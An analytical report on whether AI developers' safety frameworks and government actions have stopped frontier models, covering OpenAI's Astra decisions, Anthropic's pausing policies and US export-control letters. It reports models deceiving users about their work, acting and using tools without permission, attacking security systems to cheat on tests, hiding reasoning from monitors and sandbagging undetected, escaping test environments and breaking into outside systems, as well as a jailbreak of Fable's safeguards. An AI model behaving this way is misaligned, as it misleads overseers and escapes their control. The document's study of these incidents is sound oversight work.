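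The check can fail because people may not know what they would do. In a role-play that Armstrong describes in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, groups acted as managers of a company whose drug had turned out to be dangerous. None of the 57 groups that played under ordinary instructions was willing to take it off the market, and 79% took active steps to keep it there. Yet 97% of people who answered a questionnaire called that decision irresponsible. Most of the players would probably have said the same if asked beforehand. A written promise to stop is therefore more believable from an organisation that has already stopped something after a bad result.

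## Have AI developers' own gates stopped a model?

AI developers' own gates have stopped a model at least once. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release because it had done badly in safety tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a better model. The other stops on record at OpenAI and Anthropic were delays or limited releases. When OpenAI paused training or its own staff's use of a model, the cause was usually an incident that its scheduled tests had not prevented.

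### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results require extra safeguards or a stop. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities a model might have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing non-profit METR, lists nine developers whose policies contain them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

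OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

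The process has four steps:

1. Staff test what the model can do. They use a version that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide its abilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a deeper study first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how well they work. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
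4. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

A model that crosses a threshold can still go ahead if its safeguards are good enough. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. The group can recommend release, further tests of the safeguards, or better safeguards and different conditions. Its listed options don't include "kill", which managers can choose in Cooper's Stage-Gate, and under the framework its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

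The people who decide also aren't independent. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. The board and its committee are part of the same company, which wants to sell the model. This is closer to the Post Office accepting Horizon than to the FDA approving a drug, except that here the same company develops the model and approves it.

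SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 and gave them all low marks. It found that the companies generally failed to specify how capable a model would have to become before they paused development. OpenAI's framework does specify such a level, but OpenAI has changed what it promises to do if a model reaches it.

### OpenAI's promise about Critical models

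OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). Under it, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and only models rated high or lower after safeguards "can be developed further".

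The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the low and medium ratings. It lets OpenAI release a model rated High, and in principle one rated Critical, if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

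The 2025 wording is blunter, but read literally, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has written a standard for itself. Another passage requires the safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. The 2025 text set out detailed security requirements only for High models. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

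The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, and the announcement would at least let outsiders object, but a rival's behaviour can still lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

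### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the stronger promise and later withdrew most of it. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with its safety requirements. The October 2024 version made this commitment more specific. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause the training of equally capable models until the security was in place.

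In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the policy's threshold for helping with dangerous weapons. The policy therefore led Anthropic to add stricter safeguards, but it didn't stop the model's release.

Version 3, in February 2026, no longer promised that Anthropic would stop if its rivals did not. It separated Anthropic's own commitments from what it thought the whole industry should do, and largely limited the promise to delay to situations where Anthropic had a significant lead. Anthropic reasoned that stopping while others continued would leave the most careful developers behind without making anyone safer. This is the argument about rivals from the previous section. It depends on how much of the harm a rival would cause anyway, and the company making that estimate earns money if it concludes that a rival would cause most of it.

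By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had partly swapped roles. Anthropic argued in a report that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as the company followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training.

### Limited releases before Astra

In February 2019, long before it had a framework, OpenAI held back a model over safety concerns for the first time. The model, GPT-2, wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It first published a small version, then larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay gave other researchers time to study the risk, but OpenAI had never said what evidence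 would have led it to withhold the model permanently.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had equally good tools. This was conditional approval rather than a refusal, and OpenAI later did something similar.

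OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 that spring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined the safeguards before release. OpenAI reported that it had then fixed a weakness, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on tests by its own outside contractors. Ireland's voting commission had also faced a system that was still changing, and had advised against using it. The institute had no power to hold up GPT-5.5, so the lack of evidence from its tests didn't delay the release.

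### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it could take actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

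On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first only to businesses so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The release began 27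 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The framework called for a halt to further development, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, since smaller-scale training and testing continued throughout August. In its defence, OpenAI hadn't yet concluded that Astra was Critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that it had reached that conclusion, but OpenAI's own post that day mentioned only preliminary evidence. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had already restarted the large run and approved the safeguards. OpenAI therefore never publicly held, at the same time, that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate, which is when the framework most clearly required a halt.

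The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied in September 2026 was essentially the one it had published in April 2025, so it didn't move the threshold to let Astra through. But while Astra was waiting for approval, OpenAI was still working out what safeguards a Critical model needed, and it announced that it would revise the framework. It was therefore setting the standard after seeing the model. The standard may still be a good one, so the tests themselves matter.

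OpenAI published more evidence from an internal gate than most companies do. When it tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself, though OpenAI had other defences behind it. In other tests, the models had extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

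Astra did worse than Sol on one safety result. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

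If a gate relies on testing, a model that can hide its abilities could pass by looking weaker or safer than it is. In its framework, OpenAI recommends assuming the worst about the results if testers can't overcome this hiding. Tests had already put Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity, so hidden ability there would have changed little. Hiding could matter more in the tests of good behaviour. OpenAI replies that Astra hid things mostly when researchers told it to, and that it broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall.

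### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but scrapped the release over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, 2026). Zeff reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him it was worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

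OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the best evidence so far that a developer's own gate can stop a finished model. The product was nearly ready and more capable than the one on sale, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a regulator forced the decision.

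OpenAI's 2025 framework lists deception and ignoring instructions as evidence that a model isn't safe, but it gives no score at which a model fails. Astra had also become worse on one safety measure, how easily its reasoning could be monitored, but OpenAI released it. OpenAI could reasonably treat the two cases differently, since GPT-6.1 misbehaved in ordinary testing while Astra mostly evaded monitors when asked to. But nobody outside OpenAI could have used the framework to predict which of the two models would pass.

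OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 than the word "cancelling" suggests. The cost rule in the previous section favours finishing a nearly complete product, but that assumes that stopping gives up the whole benefit. OpenAI was already working on models that it expected to be more capable, so it gave up only the benefit of selling GPT-6.1 until the next one arrived. A company that releases models often loses fairly little by dropping one, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models, Sol and Luna, within the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

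GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If it counts as a new product, OpenAI halted GPT-6.1, but if it was largely GPT-6.1 with the faults repaired, OpenAI in effect delayed the model by about a month. The same uncertainty applies to Oklo's reactor.

It is also unclear whether the successor still has the faults. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation but warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove its cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds outside those tests, and independent oversight of the decision. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone would debate withholding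 it. He added that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### Pauses in training and internal use

OpenAI has also paused use of a model that it wasn't about to release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the usual pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

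The two-week training pause came after a security incident in July, in which OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI has described the link between the two slightly differently at different times. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident, as Forlini reported, but in a September post it said the pause followed the incident and was meant to make the training systems more secure. Astra wasn't involved in the incident, and OpenAI didn't conclude that the model might be Critical until August. The incident therefore seems to have been the main reason for the pause, and Astra's worrying results a further reason for caution.

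OpenAI said the pause delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But pausing may also have helped the company keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. A company that carries on may lose skilled employees who care about safety. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason not to pause, and Freedman expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts lasted.

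OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment despite the stricter controls introduced in August. An emergency stop also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The pause covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and lasted until 1 October.

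On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay of about six weeks at his company in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a delay in training, while other press accounts describe a delayed release. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can still use the model to develop the next one, while a delay in training holds up both models.

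### Tests stopped releases, and incidents stopped training

| Case | What stopped | Trigger | How long | What came next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | Fear of misuse | Nine months | Full release | Delay |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | Hacking ability | From April | Access for selected organisations | Pass with conditions |
| OpenAI's long-task model, reported July 2026 | Staff access | Failures during use | A temporary pause | New tests | At least a delay |
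| OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Mainly an incident | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Training under stricter controls | Delay |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Release and some internal work | Scheduled capability tests | 27 days | Phased release | Delay, then pass with conditions |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident | 11 days | Training without live internet access | Delay |
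| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Alignment tests | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Product halt, or a short delay |
| Anthropic, disclosed November 2026 | Training or release, depending on the account | Anthropic's own decision | About six weeks | Work resumed | Delay |

The companies made all of these decisions themselves, and the restrictions that governments imposed in June 2026 are a separate matter. These cases include only the stops that somebody disclosed, so they can't give a refusal rate.

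In 2026, tests mostly delayed releases, while incidents mostly delayed training and internal use. Astra is a partial exception, because its test results also paused some internal work. One likely explanation for this pattern is that fewer planned tests could have stopped training and internal use. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tested models mainly before deployment, and required safeguards during development only for High and Critical models. It monitored the internal work it considered most risky, but not every training run in which a model could use tools.

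If that is right, the incidents show what happens when a stage has too few gates or its gates test for the wrong things, not that scheduled tests are useless. The July failures with the long-task model are the clearest example of the second problem, since that model had been through tests and then behaved in ways nobody had thought to test for. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare side effects, which they usually discover in patients. But a drug is a fixed product, while AI developers have to write tests for one whose abilities change every few months.

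### New gates before release

OpenAI responded by adding gates earlier in development. Astra had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. In August OpenAI also set a rule that if its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike at NASA's teleconference before the Challenger launch, the default is to stop.

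On 28 September, the day GPT-6.1 was cancelled, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. It would like these to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that AI can't yet match their rigour. By November the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

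OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes how the company tested its containment by having its strongest models try to break out of the new training environment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is better for the company to discover these weaknesses in a planned test than through another incident.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company in November. They could make it harder for the company to overlook bad results, but under the 2025 framework the chief executive still makes the final decision, subject to the board.

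Anthropic will wait a fixed 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would be enough to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by at most 84 days.

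Anthropic's waiting period is also weak because it ends after two weeks whatever anyone has found, and a waiting period is a gate only if someone decides at the end whether to go on. It could still be useful if staff spend the time testing the model and the company is willing to act on bad results. In a passage of the same essay quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, because he thinks the risk can become very small only after many years of slower development. They disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is, which a two-week wait is unlikely to settle.

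## Have governments stopped an AI model?

Governments have taken AI models away from the public, but the best-known restrictions lasted only weeks. In June 2026, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. By 9 July, OpenAI's model and one of Anthropic's were on general release. Anthropic's other model, which it had intended only for selected organisations, was available again to some of them. Italy cut off ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Its 2025 order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had no end date, but it couldn't stop people from running the model on their own computers.

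### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

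The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so it did not create a gate. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", and a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, according to Tech Policy Press. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological lead.

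Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Throughout June, therefore, companies had no finished procedure to follow.

### Anthropic takes two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The American and British governments had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the release.

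At 5.21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

The letter gave no details of the danger. It followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

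*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of how much this mattered. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, some much weaker, could write the same demonstration.

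Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But according to O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models already pose. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though officials may also have had classified evidence.

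On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reports that the department's letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. So for a few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5. This makes some sense if officials trusted the approved users more than they trusted Fable's safeguards.

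The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had disabled it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. It did not say which of these steps the government had required.

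Access to Mythos 5 took longer to restore. On 9 July it was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, according to Quartz (2026), although Anthropic also had foreign partners who wanted it.

### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials had used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and argued that the law didn't require them to.

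Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers exports for military intelligence purposes in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to almost every kind of foreigner. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

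Neither provision settles whether using a chatbot counts as an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model and let others run it.

The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on huge numbers of its answers. The Harvard essay considers this reply weak, because the rule on foreigners inside the country exempts compiled software, even though people can also reverse-engineer that with enough effort. The House of Representatives also seems to have seen a gap in the law. Rozenshtein notes that in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

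Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. After reading it, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

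### OpenAI agrees to a request

The US government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without issuing an order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to stagger the release (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI began a preview on 26 June for about 20 customers that the administration had approved. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said this arrangement shouldn't become "the long-term default", but called it the best route to a wider release.

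The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI sent staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a back-and-forth in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them.

OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had good reasons to agree. The government had taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival offline two weeks earlier, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers don't follow the voluntary route.

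Altman also confirmed that he was still discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI. A government that owned shares would profit from each release it approved, so it would no longer be an independent gatekeeper.

### Italy blocks two chatbots

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The authority's objections concerned privacy and children, not dangerous abilities. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data or shown a legal basis for training on it, and it didn't check users' ages.

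On 11 April the authority listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month. The company had to publish a clear notice, let people object to the use of their data, provide ways to correct or delete false information about them, and ask users to confirm their age. A fuller system for checking ages could follow. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. The list worked much like the FDA's refusal letters, whereas the American letter to Anthropic contained no such list.

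The same authority also asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority called this answer wholly insufficient and, on 30 January 2025, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, with no end date. Because DeepSeek disputed the authority's power over it, the two had no agreed way for the service to return.

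South Korea also stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app that February, but allowed them again about ten weeks later, after the company changed its privacy terms. DeepSeek had published its model's weights before either country acted. Anyone who had downloaded them could keep using the model, so the orders affected the company's own service and not the technology.

| Case | What the government used | How long the restriction lasted | Outcome |
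|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | An export-control letter | 19 days | Temporary reversal, in effect a delay |
| Mythos 5 | The same letter | 14 days until the first users regained access | Temporary reversal, then a pass with conditions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A request | 13 days | Pass with conditions, then general release |
| ChatGPT in Italy | A data protection order | About four weeks | Temporary reversal in one country |
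| DeepSeek's service in Italy | A data protection order | No end date | Product halt in one country |

None of these is a local halt, because other chatbots stayed available in the same country.

### Which governments can block a model now

Governments can test an AI model, demand information about it or forbid its release, and a government can have one of these powers without the others. Only the power to forbid release creates a government gate. Under voluntary testing, officials see the model only if the company agrees, and the company can ignore what they find. A reporting duty forces the company to hand over information but lets it decide whether to release the model. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but officials can't use it to stop a release.

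Testing in the United States is voluntary, backed by the possibility of another letter. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House showed a draft of its framework to selected companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Officials finalised it that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not generally released until the administration approved it. But without the text, outsiders can't tell what a company must do to pass, or whether officials can fail it.

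The EU has a clearer power to stop a model, mostly after release. Its AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before selling them. A developer must notify the European Commission when the computation used to train a model passes a threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents.

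If the Commission finds that a developer has broken these rules, or that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can ask the developer to fix the problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are legally requests, but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By default, a model stays on sale until the Commission acts. These enforcement powers began to apply only on 2 August 2026, and the Commission appears not to have used them to remove a model. So far, national data protection authorities such as Italy's have a stronger record of blocking chatbots in Europe.

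China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public. The assessment largely covers what the service might produce, including on politics. The authorities publish the services they have registered but not those they have rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

Britain, as with GPT-5.5, has voluntary testing but no power to block a release.

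### The proposals in Washington

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they would place the gate at different points. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block the deployment of models that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky. In November, he extended the idea to training.

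| Proposal | Who decides | Stage | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The new regulator | Before release | The model waits for approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The new regulator | When it judges a model dangerous | The model goes ahead unless blocked |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The new regulator, with government evaluators inside companies | During development and at release | Work goes ahead unless the regulator limits it |
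| Amodei, June 2026 | The government, advised by outside assessors | Deployment | The model goes ahead unless blocked |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The government, with outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Training, and before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Training goes ahead unless blocked, but the second step has a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals, releases would presumably go ahead unless the regulator acted, so an understaffed regulator would delay releases only under the MONITOR Act. The FRONTIER Act would also set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have less to measure a model against.

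Approval before release wouldn't by itself cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's pauses during the summer followed incidents in training and testing. The SAFE AI draft and Amodei's November plan are better suited to covering such incidents, and the draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months.

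None of these proposals is law. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Amodei has kept pressing for federal power to pause training while delaying Anthropic's own latest model. That delay could run past January if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

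### Capture, favouritism and foreign rivals

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The worry is that big companies will help write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Supporters can reply that rules for only the most capable models mostly bind companies that already spend billions. The same complaint applies to the present arrangement. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the White House framework, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A published law would at least let small developers see the rules and challenge them.

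That reply is less convincing for developers who publish their models' weights. They can't monitor their users or withdraw a model after release, so they couldn't have met the kind of conditions under which Fable 5 returned to the market. For them, a gate that requires such safeguards would amount to a ban.

The June restrictions also raised suspicions of political favouritism. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Trahan complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access". The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials did not care only about punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request and a preview, while Anthropic got an order that took effect immediately.

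In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a legal process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had asked for safeguards against favouritism days before the letter arrived. Kessler, by contrast, doubts that more regulation improves national security. Officials could still apply a vague standard unevenly under a law, but a company could cite the law in court.

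Others fear that restrictions will help China. Stamos argued that withdrawing Fable 5 was a foolish way to compete when Chinese models could do the same things. If Stamos is right about the models, the order removed a useful product and prevented very little harm. The objection is weaker when the blocked ability is one that no rival offers yet.

How much a delay matters also depends on its length. A delay of 13 or 19 days is unlikely to decide a technological race, and a company can do some of its preparation while officials test. Amodei's longer wait would recur with each much stronger model, so four such waits would add 240 to 360 days if they didn't overlap with other work. An American law could impose the same wait on every American developer but not on Chinese ones, so without an international agreement, the objection is hardest to answer when it concerns competition with China.

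## What would an AI checkpoint need in order to stop something?

An AI gate is most likely to stop a model if the model has to wait for approval and the people who approve it gain nothing from its release. Cases from other fields suggest that it also helps to write the criteria before the results come in, decide before most of the money is spent, and leave users with an alternative. None of these conditions is essential. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 even though it stood to profit from the model and had published no pass mark. AI also needs earlier gates than most technologies, because a model can cause harm during training.

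### Five conditions and the cases that break them

If a product has to wait by default, a gatekeeper can block it by doing nothing. This kept two new GM maizes out of European fields when governments couldn't agree, and kept the finished reactor at Kalkar idle for years. But the rules for Horizon and the Challenger launch also required someone to show that each was ready, and the people in charge went ahead anyway. In AI, a new model usually waits for approval from its developer, which wants to release it. Governments are independent of the developer, but outside China they mostly have to step in to stop a release.

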